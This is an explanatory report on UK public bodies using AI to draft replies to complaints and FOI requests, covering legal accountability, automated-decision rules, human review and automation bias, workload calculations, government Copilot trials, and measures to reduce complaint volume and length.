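Government departments rely on a rule from a 1943 Court of Appeal case, *Carltona*. Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service, restated it in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026), a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November 2026. She said the law draws no distinction between the decisions of officials and those of ministers. The minister therefore answers for a letter that an official approved, whether or not AI was used. It is doubtful whether the rule would cover a decision that no official had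 considered. The court relied on the minister's responsibility to Parliament for entrusting the work to a suitable official, and a minister who lets software decide has not entrusted it to any official.

Romeo also committed the civil service to "ethical and transparent deployment of AI with appropriate guardrails", according to *Constitutional reflections on the Cabinet Secretary's Annual Lecture* (Monaghan, 2026). Officials will need more detail before they can apply this general commitment to a particular letter, and a revised Civil Service Code, due in spring 2027, could supply some. Monaghan also questions Romeo's statement that the civil service's legitimacy can come only from its effectiveness, and suggests that legality contributes too. The same disagreement could arise in a complaints team if AI helped it answer every letter on time but nobody had properly considered some of them.

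In March 2024 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, held a seminar on what office holders would need to be "comfortably accountable" for AI-derived advice and decisions. The committee's wording in its *AI Seminar Summary Note* (2024) implies that they will be accountable in any case, so the open question is what assurance they need before they sign.

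A supplier may owe the public body compensation under their contract, but the complainant's dispute is still with the public body. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a bereaved customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British public body would struggle to make the same argument. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman already treats the actions of a council's contractor as the council's own, and it would be strange to excuse a council because the mistake came from software it had chosen.

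The health ombudsman requires its own staff to check AI output. That rule doesn't bind the hospitals it investigates, but a hospital that sent an unchecked AI draft would have to defend it to the ombudsman.

### What public law requires of the decision

Courts can review how a public body reached a decision, although they generally expect people to try a suitable complaints procedure first. An officer must consider the relevant facts, ignore irrelevant ones, and be willing to make an exception to a policy when the case calls for one. That last duty is easy to forget when a tool drafts replies from standard policy. Suppose the council's policy offers compensation only when a lift has been broken for eight weeks. A model working from the policy would refuse Ms A, whose lift has been broken for seven. The officer still has to consider whether her walking frame and missed hospital appointments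 justify a payment.

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes and codes do. The Housing Ombudsman's code, for example, requires a landlord's reply to state the decision and the reasons for it. AI creates an unusual risk here because a model can write persuasive reasons for almost any outcome. The letter should give the reasons that led the officer to the decision, but an explanation the model writes afterwards may give different ones.

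A public body can find it hard to correct an AI-written explanation later. In *Ermakov*, a homelessness case from 1995, the Court of Appeal refused to let Westminster council defend its decision with different reasons from those in its letter. A council that sent an AI-written justification without checking it could face the same problem. It might also have to keep a promise it never intended to make, since courts sometimes hold public bodies to clear assurances they have given to particular people.

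### The rules on automated decisions

Data protection law adds separate rules for decisions in which no person plays a meaningful part, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote them. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* confirms that all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

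Under the ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (March 2026), the rules on automated decision-making apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and there is no meaningful human involvement. The body must then tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and give them access to human intervention.

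Most replies to complaints will probably fall outside these rules, even if nobody reads them before they go out, because their effects aren't significant enough. For example, a council's refusal to apologise for a late bin collection doesn't change anyone's legal position. Refusing an FOI request is more likely to be covered, since the requester has a statutory right to the information, and a refusal based on the person's past behaviour would use personal data. A decision on whether to pay a tenant compensation could also be covered, depending on the amount and the tenant's circumstances.

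| What the software does | What the officer does | Likely position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords a reply that the officer has written | Checks that the meaning is the same | Outside the rules, because the officer decided |
| Proposes a finding and a remedy | Reads the evidence and can reach a different finding | Outside the rules, because the officer's involvement is meaningful |
| Proposes a finding and a remedy | Approves the letter without opening the file | Within the rules if the decision is significant |
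| Rejects the complaint and sends the letter | Nothing | Within the rules if the decision is significant |

Sorting complaints can count as making decisions about them. The ICO gives the example of a hospital system that ranks incoming patients by urgency, which is covered by the rules on automated decisions if no human is meaningfully involved. Summarising a meeting usually isn't covered. Software that sends a complaint to the parking team is more like the meeting example, but putting a safeguarding complaint at the bottom of the queue is more like ranking patients, because the delay itself could do serious harm.

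The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data. Software alone may not take a significant decision based even partly on such data unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly agreed to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. The second is that there is a substantial public interest in using the data, and the decision is either required or authorised by law or necessary for a contract. Ms A's letter mentions her walking frame and hospital appointments, so her council would have to consider this restriction before automating a decision on her compensation. An NHS complaints team would face this restriction in nearly every case.

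Anyone who suspects that software decided their case can complain to the public body about its use of their data. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes that a statutory procedure for such complaints began on 19 June 2026. A data complaint doesn't in itself oblige the body to reconsider the original complaint.

### What meaningful human review takes

A reviewer who only clicks "approve" is not meaningfully involved. The ICO's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, said someone should weigh up and interpret the result before applying it to a person. *Automated decision making*, a briefing on the 2026 draft by the law firm Burges Salmon, adds that the reviewer must be involved at the right point and have suitable training, the relevant information and the power to change the outcome.

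Time is the easiest practical requirement to check. If an officer reads Ms A's 20 pages at two minutes a page and spends another 20 minutes on the repair records, the review takes an hour. A manager who approves 20 letters in a four-hour afternoon has 12 minutes for each.

The reviewer also needs the original complaint and the evidence, and needs authority just as much. The Housing Ombudsman's code requires complaints officers to have the authority and autonomy to resolve disputes. An officer who can send the AI's proposed refusal at once, but needs a manager's permission to offer £100, has a strong incentive to send the refusal.

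Organisations can misjudge how well their staff review automated output. The ICO found that when employers described recruitment software as a support for human decisions, there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Recruiters and complaints officers face different pressures, but a busy complaints office could also overestimate its own review.

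### Whether reviewers notice a bad draft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) tested a task similar to a complaints officer's. Twenty American family doctors used AI drafts to answer simulated patient messages, and four of the drafts contained deliberate errors. Only one doctor dealt with the errors in all four. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

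A simulation with twenty participants can't give a reliable error rate for British councils. But the participants were qualified doctors checking short messages in their own field, which is easier than checking a long letter about events the reviewer never saw.

Training may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from an LLM. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI. For half of them, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group averaged 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice.

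The best-known experiments on officials, however, found no automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make personnel decisions using a prediction they were told came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, and neither did 1,345 civil servants in another version of the experiment. The civil servants may have been more cautious because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system had recently been in the news.

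These results are compatible, because the Dutch experiments measured whether people trusted a machine more than a person. An officer may trust AI no more than a junior colleague and still overlook a false sentence in a fluent letter. The experiments with planted errors are the better guide for complaint replies.

More accurate models could make reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 job applications each. Those given a higher-quality AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those given a lower-quality one. As an invented example, suppose that 10 in every 100 drafted replies to complaints contain a serious error and officers catch six, so four reach complainants. With a better model, only four drafts contain a serious error, but officers have relaxed and catch just one, so three still reach complainants.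 An office could measure how many errors its officers catch by occasionally planting one in a draft and stopping the letter before it goes out.

It could also record how often officers change a finding or a remedy, rather than just the punctuation. A rate near zero might mean that the drafts were excellent or that nobody was reading them, and the planted errors would help to show which.

### How a complainant can find out

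Public bodies have no general duty to state in a letter that AI drafted it. There isn't yet a norm of doing so either, according to *AI and trust in relational public services* (2026), published on 23 November by Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data. The author had complained to a conference that had listed them as a speaker without asking. The organisers took responsibility and answered the questions in their reply, which might have settled the matter if a person had written it. When the author recognised the reply as AI-written, they lost trust in the organisers, and the original mistake looked like a sign of careless reliance on AI rather than a human oversight. The author wouldn't have minded using a chatbot to book an eye appointment.

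Data protection law requires public bodies to explain in general terms how they use people's data, so a council that puts complaints through an AI tool should say so in its privacy notice. However, few people read a privacy notice before making a complaint.

Someone who wants to know how a body handled their own complaint can ask for the prompts and drafts. A subject access request is often the better way to do this, because the FOI Act exempts the requester's own personal data. Data protection law normally gives the body one month to answer. An FOI request suits broader questions, such as what standard prompt a council uses for every complaint or how many drafts its officers reject. The Information Commissioner's Office says that if a request covers conversations stored in an AI tool, the body must search the tool.

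The prompt can reveal more than the draft about who decided the outcome of a complaint. "Turn these findings into a letter" shows that an officer had already reached a conclusion, whereas "reply to this complaint" suggests that the model may have supplied it. Both prompt and draft will be unavailable if the software didn't keep the conversation and nobody copied it. Constituents also can't use the FOI Act to obtain an MP's prompts, because an individual MP is not a public authority under the Act, though they can still make a subject access request.

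Government departments have to publish algorithmic transparency records, where people can read about the tools themselves. Departments were slow to start. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the government's website in January 2025, though more have appeared since. Records can also appear late. The Department for Education published the record for its Correspondence Drafter 16 months after approving the tool for a private trial. That record names a deputy director as the tool's senior owner, but a parent could not learn from any published record who approved a particular letter.

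Any register of AI use is harder to keep complete when officials start using AI informally. Sales (2025), a speech by a UK Supreme Court judge, observes that simple chatbot interfaces make it far easier for non-specialists, including civil servants, to use AI in their work. A department may know every system it has commissioned but not which officials paste letters into a general-purpose assistant.

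Some councils explain their use of AI voluntarily. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Use of AI Technologies* states that staff use Microsoft Copilot to draft letters, that an officer checks every output before anyone uses or shares it, and that AI makes no decisions about residents. The council also promises that "a human is always accountable". The page doesn't mention complaints.

The council's promise to check everything is too broad. The same page describes a website chatbot that answers questions about waste collection, and an officer can't check each answer before the resident reads it. The promise is plausible for letters, but the council gives no figures on how long the checks take or how often officers change a draft. The page states only what the council intends, so a resident would need the file to learn what happened in a particular case.

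### What the case file should record

The Information Commissioner’s Office advises public bodies to move official information out of AI tools and into their corporate records, with a set period for keeping it. For a complaint, the natural place is the case file. An officer, a second-stage reviewer or an ombudsman could then reconstruct the decision if the file contained:

- the officer's findings on each issue, with a date showing whether they came before the draft
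- the evidence the officer read, and whether that included the whole complaint or only a summary
- the name of the AI tool, the prompt and the first draft
- any change of substance between the draft and the final letter, with the reason for it
- the name of the person who decided the complaint, and their authority to offer the remedy
- what the body told the complainant about its use of AI.

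## Whether AI replies reduce the total work

If an office halves the time it spends drafting replies, its total work falls by less than half, because staff still have to read and investigate each complaint, and some complainants will write back.

### A formula for the workload

Suppose a complaints team receives n new complaints. Staff take a hours to read and investigate each one, and d hours to write the reply or to check and correct an AI draft. A share p of the replies, the repeat contact rate, leads the complainant to write again. If every round takes as much work as the first, the team needs:

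Hours = n(a + d) / (1 − p)

Dividing by 1 − p accounts for the follow-up letters. If 100 people complain and p is 0.2, the first 100 replies bring 20 more letters, the replies to those bring four, and so on, until the team has sent about 125 replies. If p is 0.4, it sends about 167.

The inputs in this table are illustrative and don't come from a real office. Each row starts with 100 new complaints.

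| Situation | Reading and investigating | Drafting or checking | Repeat contact rate | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write the replies | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 20% | 250 |
| AI drafts the replies | 60 minutes | 25 minutes | 20% | 177 |
| AI drafts, and more people write back | 60 minutes | 25 minutes | 40% | 236 |
| Complaints get longer, and staff write the replies | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 20% | 375 |
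| Complaints get longer, and AI drafts the replies | 120 minutes | 25 minutes | 20% | 302 |

AI cuts drafting time by 58% here, but total time by only 29%. Even if the drafts needed no checking, the team would still spend 125 hours reading and investigating.

The last two rows show that AI drafting can save time while the team's total work still rises, so a manager and a caseworker can disagree about AI and both be right. When complaints take twice as long to read and investigate, AI drafting saves 73 hours compared with writing by hand, but the team still works 52 hours more than it did before complaints grew. The same happens if the number of complaints doubles, since 200 would take 354 hours with AI drafting. The GMB union's statement that AI has not eased the load, reported by 凤凰网, is therefore compatible with AI saving time on each letter.

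A minute saved on reading reduces the total as much as a minute saved on drafting. If AI summaries cut the 120 minutes by a third, roughly the reduction the Home Office recorded for asylum transcripts, the total in the last row would fall from 302 hours to 219. This estimate is optimistic because the 120 minutes include the investigation, which a summary of the letter doesn't shorten.

Repeat contact matters mainly because it can cancel out time the team has already saved. With hand-written replies, eliminating every follow-up letter would save 50 hours, which is less than AI drafting saves. But each equal rise in the repeat-contact rate adds more work than the one before. With AI drafting, a rise from 20% to 30% adds about 25 hours, and a rise from 40% to 50% adds 47. At a rate of about 43%, AI drafting no longer saves any time.

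Growth in new complaints can also cancel the saving. If they rose by 27% a year, as Wiltshire Council's did in 2025-26, the team in the example would need 225 hours after one year and 286 after two, so the saving from AI drafting would be gone in less than two years.

### Whether the exchanges are endless

The lawyer Amardeep Gill told Peters that the "endless cycle" of letters "sucks resource". Gill's colleague Matt Whelan said there was "still a massive resource requirement" even when councils used AI. Sarbjit Bakhshi thinks councils can cope by using AI agents themselves, and does not expect their costs to rise if they do.

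Gill's high rate of repeat contact and Bakhshi's low staff time per round could both be right, but the total work would fall only if each round became short enough. Suppose 90% of replies to the most persistent complainants bring another letter. A hundred complaints would then lead to 1,000 replies, and to stay within the original 250 hours the team could spend only 15 minutes on each, including the reading. An officer can't investigate a new allegation in that time. For Bakhshi's prediction to hold, software would have to handle most rounds without much human review, or something would have to end the exchange sooner.

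The formula overstates the work in some of these exchanges. If the fifth letter repeats the fourth, an officer who knows the case can deal with it in minutes. Most council complaints procedures also stop after two stages. With at most one repeat per complaint, the total is n(a + d)(1 + p), which gives 240 hours for hand-written replies and 170 with AI drafting. The saving would then disappear at a repeat contact rate of 69% rather than 43%. The true threshold is probably lower, because a second-stage review may take longer than the first reply if a different officer has to start again.

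Exchanges are more likely to go on endlessly where there is no final stage. A constituent can keep writing to an MP, and an FOI requester can follow each answer with a new request. A complainant who has exhausted a council's procedure can also try to present the same grievance as a new complaint.

Chatbots have made a second letter as easy to write as the first. If that pushed the repeat contact rate to 40% regardless of who wrote the reply, hand-written replies would take 333 hours and AI-drafted ones 236. The saving of 97 hours would be larger than when fewer people wrote back. Extra letters reduce the saving only if the AI drafts cause them, for example by getting a date wrong or ignoring the point the resident cared about most.

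An AI-drafted reply could also reduce repeat contact. Officers who are short of time leave points unanswered, and a draft that covers every agreed issue gives the resident less reason to write again. Because AI replies could either increase or reduce repeat contact, an office has to measure the effect.

### Evidence on reading time and repeat contact

Reading time has probably risen, although neither of the two accounts here includes timings. Hollie Wickens, the MP's caseworker, has done the job for ten years and still finds AI-written messages much slower to read and process, according to Сизов (2026), in *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*, a Ukrainian version of the Guardian's article. Her account is more telling than a new recruit's would be, because experience should make a caseworker faster. Amerdeep Clarke, the Local Government Ombudsman,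 told Peters that AI content makes a growing number of complaints more complex than they need to be for the ombudsman to assess them, and that this affects how quickly the ombudsman can look at people's concerns.

The Information Commissioner's Office has reported an increase in both requests and "secondary correspondence" that people appear to have written with AI. Secondary correspondence is close to repeat contact in the formula, but a rise in it doesn't prove that the number of follow-ups per reply has gone up. If requests and follow-ups both grew by 20%, that rate would stay the same. The regulator was also describing AI use by the people writing in, so its report is not evidence about AI-drafted replies.

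Newham Hospital's unquantified fall in reopened cases is closer to the point, and it suggests fewer repeat letters.

Wiltshire Council's formal complaints rose 27%, and complaints about it to the ombudsman rose 32%. If both figures cover the same year, the number reaching the ombudsman per formal complaint rose by only about 4%. The council was still considering AI for first drafts in November 2026, so this ratio is best treated as a rough baseline. A jump after the council started sending AI-drafted replies would be a warning sign, although some people go to the ombudsman because of the original decision rather than the letter.

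Peters reports that response rates at Telford & Wrekin Council dipped as its FOI requests rose by 6%. A team with no spare capacity can fall behind after a small increase, because late cases add to the queue of new ones. But staff shortages could also have caused the dip, and Peters doesn't link it to any AI tool the council was using.

A council could find out whether AI drafts lead to more letters by choosing at random which replies to draft with AI, then counting how many people in each group wrote again within, say, three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat contact from 20% to 30%, it would need about 290 replies of each kind. A council with Wiltshire's 783 formal complaints a year could collect both groups in about nine months. Comparing this year's letters with last year's would be easier but less informative, because complainants' own use of chatbots has also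 changed.

### The government's trials of office assistants

Several government bodies have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an LLM to programs such as Word and Outlook. These trials covered general office work, so they are only indirect evidence about complaints. The size of the saving also depended heavily on how it was measured.

Twelve government organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in the last three months of 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, equivalent to 13 working days a year. Users estimated their own savings in a survey, and nobody timed them. They chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and analysts used the midpoint of each range except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes.

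The survey received 7,115 responses, from about 36% of participants, and keen users seem to have been more likely to answer. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The average saving depends heavily on the people who didn't respond. If they had all saved nothing, which is too pessimistic an assumption, the average would have been about nine minutes. Ministers nevertheless told the UK Parliament (2025) that the experiment had used "a robust methodology".

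*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers the Department for Business and Trade's three-month pilot, which had 1,000 licences. In the pilot, 300 users kept diaries of the tasks they did with Copilot and estimated how long each would have taken without it. Unlike the cross-government survey, the evaluation counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the user threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot.

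The adjustment reduced the average time saved summarising emails from 0.6 hours to 0.2, and the time saved summarising research from 1.6 hours to 0.8. The time saved drafting documents fell less, from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

The department also watched staff do set tasks with and without Copilot. Writing an email took 7 minutes 30 seconds with it and 7 minutes 43 seconds without, a saving of 13 seconds. In the diaries, staff reported an average saving of 0.2 hours, or about 12 minutes, on an email. The set emails may have been shorter than the real ones, but the gap is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. But the emails written with Copilot scored higher for quality, averaging 4.7 out of 5 against 3.5.

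Summarising reports went much better. It took under 13 minutes with Copilot and nearly 42 without, and the Copilot summaries were more accurate. If complaints work is similar, AI might save more time on reading long letters than on writing short replies. But only six users and five non-users took part across all the observed tasks, so one slow reader could have shifted the averages a lot. The department treats these results as supplementary.

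In a third trial, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 similar staff without licences, and adjusted for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) puts the saving at 19 minutes a day. This is a better estimate than the cross-government figure, but it still relies on what staff reported. Users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and the department had no measurements from before the trial. Jobcentre staff and other frontline workers did not take part, so the result may not apply to people who answer the public all day.

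The figures announced in 2026 are larger but less detailed. NHS England gave Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial with 30,000 people reported savings of 43 minutes a day, according to *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026). In the same month, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, predicted that AI would save "thousands of days" of staff time at the Ministry of Justice (Civil Service World, *Lammy*, 2026). The ministry employs tens of thousands of people, so a few thousand days would be less than a day each.

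A saving of 43 minutes is slightly under 10% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and DWP's 19 minutes is about 4%. Neither would offset a 27% rise in complaints. Complaints officers could save more time because they write far more letters than the average civil servant. Current models are also better than those in the 2024 trials, but they won't make officers read case files any faster.

### From saved minutes to finished cases

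Time saved on a task reduces a backlog only if staff use it to close more cases. The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Copilot found no robust evidence that it had made staff more productive, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. This is weak evidence that nothing improved, because productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and it collected little data on it. Some users said they had used the time saved for more valuable work, while others had used it for training or a lunchtime walk.

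In *Why we need a Scaling State*, Joe Hill (2026) of the think tank Re:State blames slow gains from new technology on the way organisations adopt it. He recalls that American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s. They had used the motors to turn the same central drive shaft as before, and output improved only when managers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. A complaints team that adds AI drafting without changing its procedure may also gain little. If a manager still has to approve every letter, for instance, letters drafted faster could simply wait longer for approval.

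Hill also reports a survey of 1,265 civil servants in which 30% used AI at work, and 59% of those at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. This complicates any before-and-after comparison, because some staff may already have been using a chatbot in the "before" period.

Replying to the public may also be the wrong place to look for large savings. *Government may need to rethink its search area in the hunt for AI savings* (Bolton and Ainsley, 2026) argues that automating contact with citizens saves less than departments expect and that back-office work offers larger savings. Bolton and Ainsley are consultants at Baringa, which advises government on this kind of work and so has an interest in the question. The formula partly supports their argument, since in the example half the work on a hand-written reply is reading and investigating.

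The Department for Business and Trade has since built tools for particular tasks. Its *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) describes a Submissions Checker, which reviews documents for quality, and quotes a user's comment that AI helps to "avoid documents being returned for corrections". A returned document adds work in much the same way as a repeat complaint, because someone has to deal with it twice. A tool that checked complaint replies against the agreed issues might therefore save more work than one that wrote them faster, though a single user's comment is weak evidence for this.

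Evaluations are also slow to appear. The Department for Business and Trade tested Redbox, its in-house LLM tool, from December 2024 to March 2025, but did not publish its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), until 28 September 2026. By then DBT Assist had replaced Redbox, and the government had replaced the department with a new one.

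## Other ways to reduce the load

In the worked example of a complaints team, AI drafting cut the total hours by 29%. The team would save as much if 29 of every 100 complaints never arrived, because nobody would have to read, investigate or answer them. Shorter complaints could save more. When complaints took twice as long to read and investigate, AI drafting saved 73 hours, but cutting that time back to its old level would save 125.

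Public bodies have several ways to reduce the number or length of the complaints they receive, and most of these methods predate chatbots.

### What governments have tried

Schmitz and colleagues recorded what governments did in 84 cases of possible agentic flooding. In 56% of the cases, the government responded explicitly, usually with a narrow or voluntary measure such as advice on using AI. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 cases (25%), added friction in 14 (17%) and made small changes to the service's design in 13 (15%). Some did more than one.

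Japanese authorities used IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to block some submissions to a consultation on energy policy. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. South Korea redesigned its online courts to include a service for checking that case numbers were genuine.

Schmitz and colleagues did not measure the results of these responses, so it isn't known which of them worked. They expect friction to contain most surges, as it has contained earlier ones, and think governments are likely to choose it because it is easier to introduce than a full redesign. An agency that already takes payments can raise a fee quickly, and a cap on requests needs little new technology. A redesign can take years and may need legislation, so friction may be the only remedy that is fast enough once a surge is under way.

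However, friction disproportionately deters poorer people, people who struggle with technology and others who are already vulnerable. When in 2013 the government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for bringing employment tribunal claims, the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share that succeeded did not rise, so the fees had not just deterred weak claims. The Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in 2017 because they prevented access to justice.

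### Who gains a voice and who waits longer

A care worker who speaks English well but writes it badly used to need help from a friend, an advice centre or a solicitor to write a letter that officials would take seriously. A chatbot can now write one at any hour, free or at little cost. Amerdeep Clarke, the Local Government Ombudsman, told Peters that AI, used well, supports "the democratisation of complaint-making" and makes the ombudsman's service more accessible to people who struggle to put their concerns into words.

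Schools have seen the same effect. One interviewee told Tes, a magazine for teachers, that many parents had bad experiences of education themselves and may be reluctant to complain in person, and that using AI makes them more confident in their literacy. Ombudsman Western Australia says public bodies benefit too, because a clearer complaint makes it easier to see how to help.

mySociety warns that overloaded services may respond with "unconsidered rationing" that recreates the old friction. If a service really can't meet demand, mySociety wants it to choose its criteria openly and make them fit the purpose of the service. The Information Commissioner's Office, for instance, gives priority to FOI complaints with a public benefit. The British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly at random among applications that score above a cutoff. Rationing by friction, by contrast, favours whoever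 has the most time, money or stamina.

The main counterargument is that long complaints delay everyone behind them. *Surge in AI-assisted complaints putting extra strain on councils and schools* (Feltham, 2026) quotes an August 2026 BBC report that described AI-assisted documents dozens of pages long. If an officer answers 20 complaints in order, at two hours each, the last person gets a reply after 40 hours of work. If ten of the earlier complaints each take an extra hour to read, the wait rises to 50 hours. The last person may have written three lines by hand, and may be no better at formal letters than the people ahead of them.

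Measures to limit the length of complaints are easier to justify than measures to limit their number. When someone with a good claim complains for the first time, the queue grows for a reason that a public service ought to accept. Ten pages of irrelevant law help nobody, including the person who sends them. Fees and caps mostly reduce the number of complaints, although there is better evidence that AI has made letters longer than that it has made complaints more frequent.

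The table compares the main options on this basis. The times are rough estimates.

| Option | What it mainly reduces | How soon it could start | Who could lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and sample prompts | Length and errors | Days | Almost nobody, but many people won't see the advice |
| A phone call | Confusion about what the person wants | At once, if staff have time | Deaf people and people at work, if the call is compulsory |
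| Word limits | Length | Weeks | People with complicated cases |
| Online form only | Data entry, and length if the boxes have limits | Weeks or months | People who are offline or need help |
| Fees | Numbers | Quickly where the law already allows them | People with little money |
| Identity checks | Fake and repeated requests | Months or years | People without documents or afraid to give their name |
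| Publishing information | Duplicate requests | Weeks for a single set of records | Few people, though some will still need a paper copy |
| Fixing the cause | Complaints of every length | Days for a lift, years for a care service | Nobody |

### Advice on using a chatbot

The quickest way to reduce the load is to tell people how to get a better letter from the chatbot. Dover District Council's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to help write your complaint* includes a sample prompt for residents to copy. The prompt contains instructions to put events in date order, remove repetition, state the outcome the person wants, leave out legal terms and add nothing the person has not provided.

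Ms A, the tenant with the broken lift, could paste in this prompt with the facts that matter. Her complaint would probably fit on one page, and the officer would see the urgent part immediately. Ms A would also be less likely to cite an invented 48-hour repair rule.

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Using AI to help write your complaint* (2026) offers five prompts, each for a different part of the job. They help a person to:

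- put events in order
- list what the organisation did wrong, without assumptions
- describe each issue in simple language and in their own voice
- explain how the problem affected their daily life and how they felt
- rewrite a draft as a clear, polite complaint with no invented facts.

The fourth prompt may be the most useful, because it covers the information that chatbots tend to bury. Croydon Council warns in *Using AI to help you with your complaint* that AI can mask people's vulnerabilities. Some residents did not understand the council's reply because the AI-assisted version of their complaint had lost their real concerns. Good prompts therefore help the complainant as well as the office, and could prevent a second letter.

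Dover and the ombudsman also tell people to replace names with placeholders such as "the officer" or "the nurse" while they use the chatbot. People can add the real details when they fill in the complaint form.

Other bodies can copy such advice with little effort. Mid Cheshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust says it took its information from the ombudsman, and the prompts in North Devon Council's *Helpful AI prompts for writing your complaint or general enquiries* closely resemble the ombudsman's. For FOI requests, the Information Commissioner's Office provides wording for public bodies to put on their websites. Stockport Council's *Using AI to contact the council* uses much of it, including advice that people ask only for information they want.

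Local advice can cover mistakes that a national template would miss. Ceredigion County Council in west Wales has added a section on AI to its complaints policy, according to *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* (Wallace, 2026). Residents had been citing laws that apply in England but not in Wales. A resident might not notice this mistake, because the law is real.

None of these bodies reports whether its advice has changed the complaints it receives. Many people will never see the advice, because they go straight to a chatbot. The best place for a sample prompt is probably beside the box where people paste their letter. A council could show the prompt to a random half of the people who open the form, then compare the length and number of false citations in the two groups' complaints.

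People may also ignore the advice because they worry that their own words won't be taken seriously, a concern Croydon acknowledges. If they have learned that a manager will phone them when they threaten legal action, but that a plain complaint gets a standard reply, they have good reason to keep the threat.

### Talking to the complainant

In September 2026 GPs' representatives tried to persuade patients to complain in their own words. *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI* (Pye, 2026) describes guidance that began with Gloucestershire's local medical committee, which represents the county's GPs. Other committees have adapted it for their own practices. The guidance warns that the practice may have to call the patient to check details in an AI-written complaint, which delays the response.

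A phone call may still be the fastest way to understand a confusing letter. Ombudsman Western Australia tells public bodies to phone or write to a person whose complaint is unclear and ask them to explain it in their own words. If staff can understand the problem, it does not matter whether the person used AI. When a complaint raises many issues, Stockport NHS Foundation Trust similarly discusses it with the person so that both agree what the trust will investigate.

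A 15-minute call takes less staff time than an extra hour of reading and investigation, and officers can start making calls immediately without new software. An officer who phoned Ms A would probably hear about the lift in the first minute. The officer would still need to read her letter, because she might not mention the request for records on page 17. Calls also don't reduce the number of complaints, although a good conversation may settle some of them.

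Deborah Evans of Lawyers in Local Government told Peters that councils were also looking at policies that would ask residents to explain their issues verbally. An optional call would help people who write badly, but a compulsory one would be another form of friction and would shut out some of the people for whom AI has been most useful, such as those with a speech impairment or severe anxiety. Councils would need to offer them a written alternative without making them argue for it.

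### Word limits and online forms

Councils were also considering fixed word limits, according to Evans. A limit of 500 words would give Ms A enough space to write about the lift but little to discuss the Canadian ruling. But a chatbot can cut a letter to 500 words in seconds, so the people whose letters prompted the limit could meet it easily. It would be hardest for someone who has to describe three years of failed care for a disabled child without using AI.

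A word limit can also lead people to split one long complaint into several short ones. If the council accepts attachments to avoid this, staff will have to read them. For FOI requests, a word limit can only be advice, because the Freedom of Information Act sets no maximum length.

Dorset Council has chosen to control the format of complaints instead. Bevins reports in *AI complaints ‘overwhelming’* that complaints there rose from under 800 to 2,400 a year over five years. One officer spends all their time entering them into the council's system. If that officer works about 1,600 hours a year, each complaint takes about 40 minutes to enter. A form that sent the details straight to the system could save most of that time, even if the complaints were no shorter.

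The council's audit and governance committee backed a plan to accept complaints only through the online form, not by email, after Tony Bygrave, the complaints manager, promised that people who could not use the form could still complain in other ways, including by phone. Andy Todd, a councillor, was uncomfortable with closing a channel and would rather have given the complaints team and complainants more support. The committee asked for a report on the effects after six months.

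Bygrave said the plan followed best practice from the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. But under the ombudsman's code, people should be able to complain in any way and to any member of staff, which is hard to reconcile with a form-only rule. The rule's effect will depend largely on who decides whether a resident is "genuinely" unable to use the form, and how. Under a strict test, a person who can complete the form only with a relative's help might still have to use it.

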